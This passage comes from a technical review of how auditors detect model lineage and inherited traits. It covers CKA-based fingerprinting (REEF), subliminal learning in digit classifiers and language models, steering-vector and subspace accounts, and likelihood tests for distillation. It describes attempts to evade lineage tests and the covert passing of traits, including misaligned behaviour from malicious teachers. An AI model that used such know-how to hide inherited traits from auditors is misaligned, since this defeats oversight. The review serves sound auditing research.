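The researchers first trained a linear classifier to tell true answers from false ones, using the layer 18 activations of Llama-2-7B, a language model by Meta. The data came from TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, with each question paired once with a true answer and once with a false one. The classifier was right 80% of the time on Llama-2-7B. Without retraining, it was right 74% to 76% of the time on four fine-tuned derivatives, and 45% to 51% of the time on four unrelated models, which is no better than guessing. The derivatives therefore still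 encoded the difference between true and false answers along much the same directions as Llama-2-7B.

A classifier of this kind expects a fixed number of neurons in a fixed order, so it cannot read a model with narrower layers, and shuffling the neurons defeats it. CKA has neither problem. REEF therefore replaces the classifier with a short procedure:

1. Run the same 200 TruthfulQA inputs through the source model and the suspect model.
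2. Record the activations at layer 18 of each model, which gives two activation matrices with 200 rows.
3. Compute linear CKA between the two matrices.
4. Treat a high score as a sign that the suspect derives from the source.

Averaged over comparisons between many layers, models derived from Llama-2-7B had a similarity to it of 0.9585, while unrelated models such as Mistral-7B and Qwen-1.5-7B had a similarity of 0.2361. The gap was slightly wider at layer 18 alone (0.9973 against 0.2223), so the researchers used that layer for their remaining tests.

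The low score for unrelated models depends on the probe inputs. As Zhang and colleagues increased the number of inputs from 10 to 1,000, scores for derived models stayed close to 1, while scores for unrelated models fell and levelled off below 0.2. This is consistent with ordinary CKA's upward bias when there are few inputs. The gap between derived and unrelated models also depended on the type of text, at about 0.8 on TruthfulQA but only about 0.5 on ToxiGen, a set of statements about minority groups. *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (2026) has since re-examined whether CKA is reliable with so few inputs, and whether high similarity is specific to models with a common origin.

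### Heavy fine-tuning

An auditor with both models' weights could compare them directly, without running either model. The simplest method puts each model's weights into one long list and takes the cosine between the two lists, which is 1 if they point in the same direction and close to 0 if they are unrelated. The main advantage claimed for REEF is that it still works after fine-tuning has changed the weights a lot.

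The table gives scores for six models derived from Llama-2-7B. The first column of weight cosines comes from the original REEF experiments. The second comes from *AttnDiff* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a later lineage method that applies linear CKA to attention patterns.

| Derived model | Further training (tokens) | REEF | Weight cosine, 2024 | Weight cosine, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-finance-7B | 5 million | 0.9950 | 0.9979 | 0.9979 |
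| Vicuna-1.5-7B | 370 million | 0.9985 | 0.9985 | 0.9985 |
| WizardMath-7B | 1.8 billion | 0.9979 | 0.0250 | 0.9965 |
| Chinese-LLaMA-2-7B | 13 billion | 0.9974 | 0.0127 | 0.9390 |
| CodeLlama-7B | 500 billion | 0.9947 | 0.0105 | 0.5301 |
| Llemma-7B | 700 billion | 0.9962 | 0.0098 | 0.5052 |

Llemma's further training used 700 billion tokens, about a third of the 2 trillion Meta used to train Llama-2-7B. Its REEF similarity to Llama-2-7B was still 0.9962, while the weight cosine in the same experiment was almost zero. A second weight measure, based on shuffle-resistant quantities computed from the last two layers, fell to 0.2257.

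The later figures make weight comparison look like less of a failure. A cosine of about 0.5 is far from 1, but in both papers, a model that retains Llama-2-7B's weights scored only 0.0194 against OpenLLaMA, which has the same architecture but separately trained weights. By that standard, 0.5052 would be strong evidence of lineage. The two papers agree on every REEF score in the table to four decimal places, so they disagree only about how to compare the weights.

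Other similarity measures may detect lineage as well as CKA or better. On a benchmark of small GPT-2 models with known ancestry, *Training Leaves Traces* (2026) reports scores of 0.99 for SVCCA and 0.86 for CKA.

### Shuffled neurons and different widths

REEF has a clearer advantage over a plain weight comparison when a developer disguises the copy by shuffling its neurons. If *P* is a matrix that reorders the columns of the activation matrix *X*, the table of dot products that linear CKA uses stays the same:

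*(XP)(XP)ᵀ = XPPᵀXᵀ = XXᵀ*

Zhang and colleagues shuffled the neurons of Llama-2-7B, Mistral-7B and Qwen-1.5-7B. The REEF score between each shuffled model and its original was exactly 1, while the cosine similarity between their weights was 0. The REEF score was also 1 after they multiplied everything by 0.8. But their proof covers only scaling all the neurons by the same factor, not scaling each neuron by a different factor, which can change linear CKA.

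CKA can compare layers of different widths because 200 probe inputs give a table of dot products with 200 rows and 200 columns, however many neurons the layer has. For example, Sheared-LLaMA-1.3B, a pruned version of Llama-2-7B, has layers of 2,048 neurons where the original has 4,096. CKA can compare the two models' activations without first matching their neurons, even though their weight matrices differ in size and so cannot be subtracted.

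REEF tests whether its similarity scores reflect a common architecture instead of a common origin by comparing Llama-2-7B with OpenLLaMA-7B and Amber, which share the Llama architecture but which other groups trained from scratch on different data. Both scored low, as did Llama-3-8B, a later model from Meta, which also developed Llama-2-7B. These results suggest that neither a common architecture nor a common developer is enough to produce a high score.

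The unrelated models in these comparisons all differed from Llama-2-7B in both training data and starting weights. A useful control, missing here, would be a pair of models with the same architecture and training data but different random starting weights. It would show how much of a high score comes from the starting weights alone.

Zhang and colleagues also tried to evade their own test by fine-tuning OPT-1.3B, a small Meta model, with an added penalty for resembling the original. When the model also had to learn an ordinary writing task, the penalty did not reduce the similarity, however heavily they weighted it. When the penalty was the only objective, the similarity fell, but the model answered every prompt with strings such as "and and and". This is encouraging for auditors, but the penalty applied to the similarity of the two models' logits, not of the hidden activations that REEF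 compares, so a developer who penalised the layer 18 score directly might have more success.

Like any comparison of activations, REEF cannot be used on a closed model. It also does not test for inherited traits. Llemma, a specialist mathematics model, scores 0.9962 for similarity to Llama-2-7B, although the two behave quite differently. As with R1 1776, correctly identifying a model's lineage provides only weak evidence about its behaviour.

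### A digit classifier trained on noise

For traits, the strongest evidence comes from *Covert Trait Propagation Is Representation Alignment* (Chauhan and Shah, 2026), which adapts a small experiment from the original work on subliminal learning by Cloud and colleagues. The "trait" is the ability to recognise handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard set of small greyscale images.

The network takes the 784 pixels of an image, passes them through two hidden layers of 512 neurons, and produces 13 outputs. Ten are logits for the digits 0 to 9, and the other three are auxiliary outputs with no assigned meaning.

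The teacher trains on labelled digits using only the ten digit logits. No training signal reaches the weights that produce the three auxiliary outputs, so they keep their random starting values. The auxiliary outputs still change, because they depend on hidden layers that are being trained on the digits.

The student starts from the same random weights as the teacher and trains only to match the teacher's three auxiliary outputs on images of random noise. The training data contains no digits or labels, and the loss does not include the student's digit logits. When the researchers tested those logits on real digits, the student classified 54.3% correctly, compared with 10% for guessing.

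Chauhan and Shah considered two explanations. The first is that the auxiliary outputs carry enough information about digits. The second is that the shared starting weights give the two networks a common coordinate system, and training on noise aligns the student's hidden activations with the teacher's. In that case, the student's untrained digit logits would work because they are computed from activations much like the teacher's.

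In one experiment, a student trained with all layers free to change reached 42.3% accuracy. Freezing the weights between the input and the first hidden layer cut accuracy to 15.2%, while freezing the output weights left it at 38.2%, a drop within the noise. The student's important learning therefore seems to happen in the first layer.

The output weights still have to match. In a separate set of runs with a baseline of 64.3%, giving the student new random output weights before training reduced accuracy to 9.3%. Replacing only the weights for the three auxiliary outputs reduced it to 38.0%.

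In another experiment, Chauhan and Shah averaged the auxiliary outputs of several teachers with different random initialisations. The student's accuracy fell from 64.3% with one teacher to 34.8% with two and 19.8% with five. The averaged outputs carried about as much information about the digit as a single teacher's, roughly 1.8 to 2.0 bits. They conclude that alignment is the limiting factor, because the student cannot align with several incompatible coordinate systems at once.

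This is reasonable, but the information estimate is less conclusive than it looks. It measures how much the teachers' outputs reveal about real digit images, whereas the student learns only from their outputs on noise. The outputs on digit images could stay equally informative about the digits while the outputs on noise became harder to learn from.

The baselines also vary between experiments, with the same basic set-up giving average accuracies of 42.3%, 54.3% and 64.3%. The paper attributes this to separate sets of random seeds, but the gaps are several times larger than the spread within each set. The drops from freezing the first layer and from adding teachers are too large for this variation to explain, but small differences between experiments mean little.

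### Testing the link with CKA

The result most relevant to auditors is a sweep over 16 initialisations. Chauhan and Shah kept the student's starting weights *θ_S* and moved the teacher's starting weights away from them:

*θ_T = θ_S + λδ*

Here *δ* is a fixed set of random numbers about as large as the initial weights, and *λ* runs from 0 to 1.5. The two networks start from identical weights when *λ* is 0 and from practically independent weights when it is 1.5. For each value of *λ*, the researchers measured the student's accuracy and the linear CKA between teacher and student at the second hidden layer, using 10,000 digit images as probe inputs. Both fell along a smooth S-shaped curve as *λ* increased, with a correlation of 0.98 between them.

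CKA and accuracy both depend on *λ*, which limits how useful their correlation is to an auditor who wants to predict from activations how much of the trait has transferred. As *λ* rises, the hidden layers start further apart, the output weights match less well, and both CKA and accuracy fall. Almost anything else that changes steadily with *λ* would also correlate strongly with accuracy. The distance between the two sets of starting weights, for example, would probably predict it well. The correlation therefore cannot show that similar activations cause the transfer, or that CKA would predict accuracy if something other than *λ* caused the difference.

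The paper's learning-rate experiment provides such a case. The researchers varied the teacher's learning rate, which sets how far the weights move at each training step, while keeping the starting weights identical. At a rate of 0.001, the teacher reached 96.2% accuracy and the student 49.9%. At 0.01, the teacher still reached 94.8%, but the student fell to 10.4%, which is chance level, and CKA was 0.89.

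| Experiment | CKA | Transfer to the student |
|---|---|---|
| Learning rate, best transfer | 0.96 | About 57% accuracy |
| Learning rate of 0.01 | 0.89 | None (10.4% accuracy) |
| Initialisation sweep, midpoint | About 0.85 | About half the effect remains |
| Initialisation sweep, far end | Below about 0.70 | None |

No single CKA threshold works even within this one small network. In the initialisation sweep, a CKA of 0.89 would indicate that more than half the effect remained, but in the learning-rate experiment a student with the same score did not inherit the trait at all. An auditor who set the threshold at 0.85 would wrongly conclude that this student had inherited the trait, while one who set it at 0.90 would miss students in the sweep that had inherited much of it.

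This is unsurprising because linear CKA is invariant to rotation. Chauhan and Shah argue that teacher and student must share a coordinate system, but CKA can't test for this. If the student learned a rotated copy of the teacher's hidden activations, CKA would be 1, but the student's output weights would use the wrong directions. CKA can show that two layers arrange their inputs in the same way, but not that the same output weights would work for both.

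The researchers are fairly cautious about generalising their results. They describe the learning-rate threshold as specific to this architecture. They have not validated CKA as a detector in realistic distillation, or shown that using several teachers would block unwanted traits while preserving useful abilities. They call it an open question whether the findings hold for models with 7 billion or more parameters. The paper includes experiments on a language model with 1 billion parameters, but these do not use CKA and concern a different effect, in which mentioning a number makes the model more likely to name a particular animal.

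### The output-head account

Two months earlier, Brockers, Ventzke and colleagues (2026) proposed a rival explanation in *Learning Through Noise*. They argue that the transfer depends on compatible output heads, not on a common starting point in the hidden layers. An output head is the final set of weights that turns the last hidden layer into outputs. In their network, the student trains an auxiliary head on noise but never trains the class head, which produces the digit logits.

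Each auxiliary output is a weighted sum of the last hidden layer's activations. One sum gives little information about the layer, but a student that can match many different sums on many different noise images has probably reproduced the hidden activations behind them. In that case, the student's hidden layers can start out different from the teacher's, as long as they are flexible enough to learn the same function and the class head can use the resulting activations.

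Brockers and colleagues tested this by giving the student new random weights in one part of the network at a time:

- With new hidden layers, transfer became weaker, but it recovered once there were enough auxiliary outputs.
- With a new auxiliary head, transfer mostly failed, because the student was matching its teacher through the wrong weighted sums.
- With a new class head, accuracy stayed at chance however many auxiliary outputs there were.

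Transfer also occurred when the student had one more or one fewer hidden layer than the teacher, and when the student was a convolutional network, a different architecture designed for images. In these tests the two models shared only their output heads.

A common starting point probably looked so important to Chauhan and Shah because their student had only three auxiliary outputs to match. Many different hidden layers could produce the same three outputs, so a student that began close to the teacher had a large advantage.

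The class-head result is also a counterexample to using CKA to detect inherited behaviour. The class head takes no part in the student's training, so replacing it beforehand does not change the hidden activations the student ends up with. The student with the original head recognises digits and the one with the replacement guesses, but their hidden activations have the same CKA with the teacher's. The second student may still have the teacher's knowledge in its hidden layers and lack only a way to express it, which would matter if a later developer trained a new head. But an auditor who used CKA to judge how the student behaves now would get the wrong answer.

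Activations still matter in the output-head account. Brockers and colleagues found that successful training brings the student's hidden representations closer to the teacher's, and their theory requires both this and a class head that fits. A hidden-layer CKA score is evidence about the first condition but not the second. This may explain why transfer collapsed at a CKA of 0.89. A high learning rate can move the teacher's class head far from the student's, even if the hidden layers still arrange the digits in similar ways.

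They also derived how quickly a mismatch in the auxiliary head does damage. Suppose somebody adds random noise to the student's auxiliary head before training. Let *r* be the typical size of the noise in one row of the head, divided by the typical size of the row itself. For small *r*, and at the start of training, the cosine between the student's weight changes and the teacher's is on average at most

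*(cosine without noise) / √(1 + r²)*

Noise half as large as the weights (*r* = 0.5) therefore lowers the alignment by at least 11%. In experiments, this bound closely matched alignment in the first hidden layer, but alignment in the second layer fell faster than predicted.

Identical starting weights are not sufficient either. When Brockers and colleagues made the last hidden layer very wide, the teacher still learned the digits, but the student eventually failed. The two had started with the same weights, but their heads diverged during training.

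### Other evidence from digits and language models

Two later studies of the same digit task seem to favour a common initialisation. In *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (Li, Ying and colleagues, 2026), a student with the teacher's starting weights reached 75.16% accuracy, and one with different starting weights reached 9.52%. This comparison does not separate the two accounts, because a new random start normally replaces the output heads along with the hidden layers. Accuracy was 73.11% when the researchers froze both heads and trained only the hidden layers, and at chance when they trained only the auxiliary head. This fits the idea that the student learns in its hidden layers while the heads serve as fixed readouts.

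Madl (2026), in *Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning*, also found no transfer between different random starts, and offers a better-tested predictor than CKA. The predictor is the cosine between the student's first weight update and the teacher's total change in weights during training. An auditor with the teacher, its starting weights and the distillation inputs can compute it before the student is trained. Across 54 kinds of noise, its rank correlation with the students' eventual accuracy was about 0.95. Teacher and student shared their starting weights in all 54 cases, so unlike in the CKA sweep, a growing distance between those weights cannot explain the correlation.

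Madl then predicted the results for five new kinds of noise before training any students on them, and was off by 5.9 percentage points on average. He had expected little transfer from one of these, noise with only fine detail, but the measure predicted 81.5% accuracy and the student reached 82.5%. Nobody has yet run a comparable test of CKA, using its score to predict a student's behaviour before measuring that behaviour.

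Even this predictor did not carry over to language models. Madl trained teachers to favour a single word, then trained students to match the teachers' probabilities for every word except that one. In Pythia-410M, a small open model, the student's probability of producing the excluded word still rose from about 0.00007 to about 0.5. The effect depended on the output weights, where related words such as "seven" and "eight" overlap. When Madl edited the favoured word's output weights to remove this overlap, the probability dropped below 0.001. By contrast, a tendency to agree with the user's false statements passed mainly through the hidden layers.

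Output weights therefore matter in at least some language models, which gives the output-head account some support outside digit recognition. The account might also help explain why traits rarely pass between model families, whose vocabularies and output weights differ. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) found that none of three animal preferences transferred between OLMo and Qwen models in either direction. But model families also differ in their hidden layers, and Brockers and colleagues leave open whether their account extends to models that split text into different tokens.

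## The view that traits sit in a few directions that whole-layer scores miss

A layer of 4,096 neurons has 4,096 independent directions, and a trait may depend on only one of them. A student could gain or lose the trait while a whole-layer score hardly changed. In the two-feature example, linear CKA was 0.9999 even though the student lacked the teacher's owl feature. Researchers who take this view want auditors to find the trait direction and compare the two models along it.

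There is good experimental evidence that some traits occupy only a few directions, but much less evidence that a similarity score along such a direction detects inheritance better than a whole-layer score.

### A hidden label in BERT-tiny

Okatan, Akbaş and colleagues (2025), in *Seed-Induced Uniqueness in Transformer Models*, compared the two kinds of score directly. They used artificial sentences of the form "a b then c; report status", where *a*, *b* and *c* each stand for one of ten words. Each sentence has a public label, which records whether *a* and *b* are the same word, and a private label. The private label is a pseudo-random bit that depends on all three words and is unrelated to the public label.

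The teacher was BERT-tiny, a very small language model that summarises each sentence in 128 activations. It learned to predict both labels. The students had the same architecture but could output only the public label. They trained to match the teacher's probabilities for that label, so nothing in their training rewarded encoding the private one.

After distillation, the researchers froze each student and trained a simple linear classifier, called a probe, to predict the private label from the student's 128 activations. They defined leakage as the probe's accuracy minus 0.5, so a leakage of 0.2 means the probe was right 70% of the time.

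They also computed two CKA scores between each student and the teacher. The whole-layer score, which they call global CKA, uses all 128 activations. For the subspace score, they trained a probe for the private label on the teacher and took its weights as the trait direction, *u*. If *X* and *Y* are the centred activation matrices of teacher and student, the subspace score is the linear CKA between *Xu* and *Yu*. Each of these is a single column with one number per sentence, so the score is just a squared correlation:

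*subspace CKA = corr(Xu, Yu)²*

| Student's starting weights | Distillation sentences | Whole-layer CKA | Subspace CKA | Leakage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher's | Same as teacher's | 0.979 | 0.630 | 0.236 |
| Teacher's | Different | 0.975 | 0.608 | 0.218 |
| Random, first seed | Same as teacher's | 0.845 | 0.241 | 0.120 |
| Random, second seed | Same as teacher's | 0.922 | 0.207 | 0.133 |
| Random | Different | 0.974 | 0.248 | 0.200 |

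Students that started from random weights had whole-layer scores of up to 0.974, but their subspace scores were all below 0.25 and they leaked less than the other students. Okatan and colleagues conclude that whole-layer similarity is an unreliable guide to leakage, and that alignment along the trait direction is what matters.

### Testing the subspace score

The figures don't support this view. Across the five conditions, whole-layer CKA has a correlation of about 0.90 with leakage, compared with about 0.83 for subspace CKA. Whole-layer CKA also ranks all five students correctly by leakage, while subspace CKA swaps the two that leaked least. Two students have nearly the same subspace score (0.241 and 0.248), but one leaked 0.120 and the other 0.200. Five students are too few to show that whole-layer CKA is the better predictor, but the results don't show that it is worse.

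The subspace score also depends on the teacher's coordinates. The direction *u* is defined by the teacher's neurons, so it is close to an arbitrary direction in a student that started from different random weights. Suppose the student's activations were a rotated copy of the teacher's, *Y = XR*. A probe trained on the student would read the private label as accurately as one trained on the teacher, and whole-layer CKA would be 1. But the subspace score would compare *Xu* with a different column, *XRu*, and could be very low. The low subspace scores of the randomly initialised students are therefore partly due to how the score is defined.

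A fairer test would fit the trait direction separately in each model, or rotate the student's activations onto the teacher's before applying *u*.

The paper also describes some students as leaking at "chance level", which is wrong if chance means guessing. A leakage of 0.120 (95% confidence interval 0.090 to 0.154) is an accuracy of 62%. The paper even applies the phrase to the student in the last row, from which a probe could read the private label 70% of the time, compared with 71.9% for the teacher.

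But guessing may be the wrong baseline. The private label depends on the words in the sentence, and a network trained without the teacher still encodes something about those words, so a probe might predict the label fairly well from that alone. The experiment needed a control student trained on the public label without a teacher. Without one, the 0.120 could reflect partial inheritance or none.

Another problem is that the students that leaked most started as copies of the *trained* teacher, which had already learned the private label. Okatan and colleagues call these "same-seed" students. Their leakages were 0.236 and 0.218, close to the teacher's 0.219, so they may have kept the leakage they started with, without any transfer during distillation. In the owl experiments, however, the student starts as a copy of the base model from before the teacher acquired the trait.

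The researchers also tried to reduce leakage by penalising student activations along *u*. The subspace score fell from 0.630 to 0.541, and leakage fell from 0.236 to 0.212. Their theory predicts a fall in leakage, but the new value is still inside the confidence interval of the old one (0.203 to 0.268).

### Students learn the teacher's steering vector

*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* gives much better evidence that traits can depend on a single direction. A steering vector is a list of numbers, one per neuron, that researchers add to a model's activations while it runs to change its behaviour. The study tested whether a system prompt such as "You love cats" acts on the teacher much like a steering vector, and whether the student learns that vector from the numbers the teacher generates.

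The researchers computed one vector for the teacher and one for the student. The teacher here is the base model plus a trait prompt. Let *h* be the activations of a layer at the marker that opens the model's reply, averaged over many number-sequence requests. Then

*v_teacher = h(base model, trait prompt) − h(base model, neutral prompt)*

*v_student = h(student, neutral prompt) − h(base model, neutral prompt)*

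Teacher and student both start from the base model, so the two vectors use the same coordinates and their cosine is meaningful. The cosine between the student's shift and the teacher's vector rose steadily during training on number sequences. For a control student trained on numbers from an unprompted teacher, it stayed at about 0.1.

A high cosine similarity alone would not show that the direction is related to the behaviour, so the researchers added and removed each vector in two open language models, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-3-4B.

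| Vector | Effect of adding it | Effect of removing it |
|---|---|---|
| Student's | The base model expresses the trait without any fine-tuning | The student loses more than half of its trait behaviour |
| Teacher's | Numbers from a steered model with no trait prompt pass on the trait | Numbers from the prompted teacher pass on almost none of the trait |

They removed the student's vector by replacing the student's activation along that direction with the base model's value, leaving every other direction unchanged. Setting the activation along that direction to zero instead could have pushed the model into a state it never normally enters.

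The result also held when the teacher was fine-tuned to prefer cats on 400 question-and-answer pairs, which is closer to how a developer would change a model. Students of this teacher named the cat 19.2% of the time. Adding the student's vector to the base model reproduced 58% of the preference, and removing it from the student eliminated more than 80% of it. The effect also held for students trained on code and on paraphrased text.

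Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift*, intervened during training instead. They defined the trait direction as the change a trait prompt causes in the base model's log-probabilities for a fixed set of answers, not as a direction in activation space. They then penalised the student whenever it drifted too far in that direction. In a Qwen student trained on number sequences from a malicious teacher, the penalty cut the rate of misaligned answers from 29.55% to 6.45%, with little loss of accuracy on the number task.

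Each number sequence carries only a weak signal about where the student will end up, but the signal accumulates across sequences. A single training example's correlation with the student's movement along the direction was between 0.05 and 0.27. When Liu and colleagues sorted the examples into ten groups by how strongly they favoured the trait and trained a student on each group, the correlation after 200 steps was 0.77 to 0.85.

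### A matching direction without the behaviour

A student can learn the teacher's vector without showing any trait. In the steering-vector study, the researchers also steered teachers with random vectors, which have no meaning. Students trained on the numbers these teachers generated learned those vectors too, reaching cosines above 0.5 within the first 1,000 training steps. An auditor could correctly conclude from such a cosine that the student had inherited something from the teacher, but not that it had inherited a behaviour.

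The same was true of some named traits. The researchers tested 16 animals and found that the preference passed to students mainly when steering the base model with the teacher's vector also changed its answers. For raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs, neither steering nor training on the teacher's numbers had an effect. An auditor who finds a matching direction should therefore add it to the base model and check whether the behaviour changes.

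The steering-vector account has other gaps:

- Adding the student's vector to Qwen did not fully reproduce the student's love of cats, and removing it did not fully eliminate it.
- When all of a student's weights could change, the preference did not rise above the base model's in any of three models. Students of steered teachers still learned the vector under this kind of training, but less consistently.
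- The best layer and strength varied between experiments. The researchers could choose settings by looking at the behaviour they produced, which an auditor looking for an unknown trait cannot do.
- The account does not extend to the digit classifiers. When the researchers let the student learn only a constant shift in its activations, it stayed close to 10% accuracy, so the digit experiments probably involve a different mechanism.

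### Choosing the direction

"The cat direction" can mean several things, including the shift that a cat-loving prompt causes while the model writes numbers, as in the steering-vector study, and the shift caused by asking the model about cats. Hadley and Gultepe (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, used the second kind. They asked Gemma 2B and Llama 3.1 8B about each of 55 animals and subtracted the average activations from each animal's activations.

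They then made two cat-loving teachers from each model, one by adding this vector and one with a system prompt. Students of both learned to prefer cats. The steered teacher's student showed a shift in activations along the cat direction, with a sharp peak at the layer where the researchers had added the vector. The prompted teacher's student showed no such peak at any layer, even though its preference was at least as strong. An auditor who took the most obvious approach, looking for a peak along the cat direction, would have caught only the first student.

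This is consistent with the steering-vector study, which took its direction from the trait prompt. But it makes that study's method harder to use, because an auditor will rarely know what prompt a suspect teacher was given.

A trait may also take more than one direction to capture. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, Nadaf (2026) studied a model that becomes broadly harmful after fine-tuning on bad advice about one subject. Before any fine-tuning, the model read the same responses twice, once with a prompt that described the speaker as reckless and once with a prompt that described the speaker as careful. For each of four subjects, Nadaf kept the four directions, out of 5,120, that best captured the difference in activations. Much of the resulting subspace was the same across the four subjects.

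Removing this subspace from the activations throughout fine-tuning cut the rate of misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, and adding it to the original model made up to 45.4% of answers misaligned. Removing a random subspace of the same size changed nothing. This is strong evidence that a broad trait can depend on a very small part of a layer. However, Nadaf tested only one model, and removing the subspace also stopped the model from learning the narrow behaviour in the training data.

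Refusal seems to be spread across more directions. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) reports separate directions for 11 kinds of refusal, with typical cosines of 0.4 to 0.6 between them and several pairs close to perpendicular. An auditor who built a direction from refusals of dangerous requests might therefore miss a model that had inherited R1's refusals about Taiwan.

### The subject without the sign

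A direction can show what a trait is about without showing whether the model is for or against it. Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities*, found this in Qwen3-VL-8B, which processes text and images. They trained each student on 100,000 number sequences from a teacher prompted to love an animal, a colour, a pattern, an art style or an everyday object.

They built each trait direction from images. The cat direction, for example, is the average activation for photos of cats minus the average for photos of other animals. They then gave the base model and each student 160 unrelated images, such as landscapes and clouds, and measured how far the student's activations had moved along the direction.

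Of the 56 students, 53 moved towards their teacher's trait. The animal and colour students shifted by an average of 5.44% of the distance between images of other things and images of the trait. Students of a teacher with no trait shifted by an average of −0.08%. The students had seen no images during this training, so the direction detected a real and fairly general change.

All 56 students had teachers that loved the trait. For owls and the colour crimson, Amjith and colleagues also trained students of teachers that hated the trait or merely thought about it. All three kinds of student moved towards the trait by similar amounts, but their answers differed:

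| Student's teacher | Names owl as favourite animal | Names crimson as favourite colour |
|---|---|---|
| Loves the trait | 9% | 65% |
| Hates the trait | 0% | 3% |

An auditor who measured only the shift would therefore give the same verdict on a student that usually names crimson as its favourite colour and on one that rarely does.

The result for cats was different. Students of a cat-hating teacher named the cat as an animal they loved in 39% of answers, almost as often as students of a cat-loving teacher (42%) and far more often than the original model (8%). The hatred mostly failed to transfer, and the students acquired little more than a tendency to bring up cats. An auditor cannot tell from the shift along the image direction whether a student has inherited the teacher's hatred or little more than a tendency to mention the animal.

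The students' weight changes contained information about whether their teachers liked or hated the trait. When the researchers compared these changes with directions for phrases such as "love owl" and "hate owl", the correct phrase ranked first out of 90 for 11 of 19 students whose teachers hated the trait. The image directions missed this distinction because the researchers had built them by contrasting cats with other animals, or crimson with other colours. To detect an attitude, an auditor needs a direction that contrasts liking something with disliking it.

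### Knowing what to look for

The main drawback of comparing directions is that the auditor has to choose the trait first. A whole-layer score needs only two models and a set of probe inputs, but finding a trait direction also requires examples with and without the trait, or a prompt that produces it. Auditors therefore can't use this method to test for a trait that nobody has thought of. This is a serious limitation for subliminal learning, where the training data give no hint of what to test. The next section discusses methods that search for unknown traits.

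An auditor who guesses the right trait still needs controls. In the image study, the system prompts for six animals and colours shifted the base model in nearly the same direction, with cosines of 0.88 to 0.98 between them. Students' shifts had an average cosine of 0.63 with their own teacher's direction, but with directions this similar, the wrong teacher's would also have scored highly. Every student matched its own teacher best only after the researchers subtracted the average for each category, which left an average cosine of 0.31. An auditor who tested only for a preference for cats could easily mistake a general effect of such prompts for that preference.

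Students also often acquire a neighbouring trait more strongly than the teacher's own. Zhao and Zhong (2026), in *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, trained students of teachers with 30 traits in each of several categories, such as colours and cities, and measured how much every trait in the category gained. In 678 of 900 cases, some other trait gained more than the teacher's. For example, when the teacher loved vermilion, its student's log-probability for "red" rose by 10.89 compared with a control student, a more than 50,000-fold increase in probability. The log-probability for "vermilion" rose by only 0.16, or about 1.2-fold in probability.

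Directions predicted some of this spillover. Zhao and Zhong added each teacher's vector to the base model and recorded which answers became more likely. Across twelve settings, the correlation between these shifts and what students learned ranged from 0.35 to 0.81. A comparison that used only the teachers' probabilities for different numbers did somewhat worse, at 0.28 to 0.72. Both sets of correlations are averages over many pairs of traits, so they are weak evidence of how reliably a direction would identify the trait of one suspect model.

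Knowing where a trait sits does not always make its transfer predictable. Madl swapped parts between a student and its base model and confirmed that the tendency to agree with users' false statements passes through the hidden layers. A model with the student's hidden layers and the base model's output weights kept the tendency in full, while the reverse combination had almost none. But the cosine that had predicted transfer so well for digits was only about 0.06, and it did not show which training data would pass on more of the tendency.

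An auditor can reduce the risk of choosing the wrong trait by testing many candidates. But every extra direction adds another chance of a false match, so the auditor also needs scores from models known not to have the traits.

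## The view that outputs and changes from a reference model are better evidence

The most direct way to find out whether a student model has a behaviour is to run it and read its outputs. Finding out whether it inherited the behaviour also requires evidence about how it was trained. A single similarity score, whether it compares activations or outputs, can't show whether two models are alike because one learned from the other or for another reason, such as a shared base model.

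Researchers who take this view therefore look at how a student has changed since an earlier checkpoint. If it learned from a particular teacher, it should have moved closer to that teacher, and by more than it moved towards models that did not teach it.

### Likelihood relative to an earlier checkpoint

A language model assigns a probability to any text, including text that another model wrote. Training on a teacher's answers should raise the probability that a student assigns to new answers by the same teacher. Rawat, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs*, turned this into a test:

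1. Choose a set of prompts, which can differ from those behind the distillation data.
2. Collect answers to them from each candidate teacher.
3. Measure how well the student predicts each answer, using the average negative log-probability per token, *ℓ_S*. Lower values mean better predictions.
4. Measure the same quantity, *ℓ_R*, for a reference model, ideally the student's own checkpoint from before the suspected distillation.
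5. Score each answer by *ℓ_R − ℓ_S*, and pick the candidate with the highest average score.

The subtraction matters because some teachers write more predictable text than others. Suppose *ℓ_R* was 0.5 for teacher A's answers and 1.1 for teacher B's, and *ℓ_S* is 0.5 for A's and 0.8 for B's. Only the predictions of B's text have improved, which points to B, although *ℓ_S* alone would point to A.

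The researchers tested the method on 19 small students they had distilled from three teachers, with a fourth model as a decoy. The method identified the right teacher every time. Without the reference model, the students' raw likelihoods identified the right teacher for two of the seven students taught by Llama 3.3 and none of the other twelve.

A significance test then counts the prompts on which the true teacher outscores every other candidate. With four candidates ranked at random, the teacher would rank first on a quarter of the prompts on average. The chance of it ranking first on all 200 would be (1/4)²⁰⁰, or about 4 × 10⁻¹²¹, which is the smallest p-value in the controlled experiments. The largest is 3.5 × 10⁻⁷¹. These p-values rule out luck, but a candidate could also rank first consistently because it writes like the real teacher, which might not be among the candidates.

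The method also worked on seven public models with a known teacher, DeepSeek's R1, ranking R1 first among ten candidates for each. Six were the smaller models that DeepSeek distilled from R1, and the other was s1.1-32B, which an outside group trained on R1's answers. But when Rawat and colleagues used R1's final answers without its written reasoning, the method identified R1 for none of the seven. This is a serious limitation, since the full reasoning of many commercial models is hidden.

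Identifying the teacher does not show which of its traits the student acquired. The six DeepSeek models almost never censor their answers the way R1 does, so an auditor could correctly name R1 as their teacher and still wrongly predict how they answer questions on Chinese politics.

It is harder to decide whether any of the candidates was the teacher. Rawat and colleagues required the best candidate to beat the runner-up by a minimum margin on two separate prompt sets. The test detected all 12 controlled students of the two reasoning models, but only one of the seven taught by Llama 3.3. It also detected six of the seven R1 students, and it did not wrongly identify another model as their teacher when R1 was removed from the list. However, the researchers set the margin for each R1 student using the other six, and an auditor will rarely have several known students of the same suspected teacher.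 When they set the margin without any of that teacher's students, the test identified the wrong model in 5 of 19 cases.

### Control teachers

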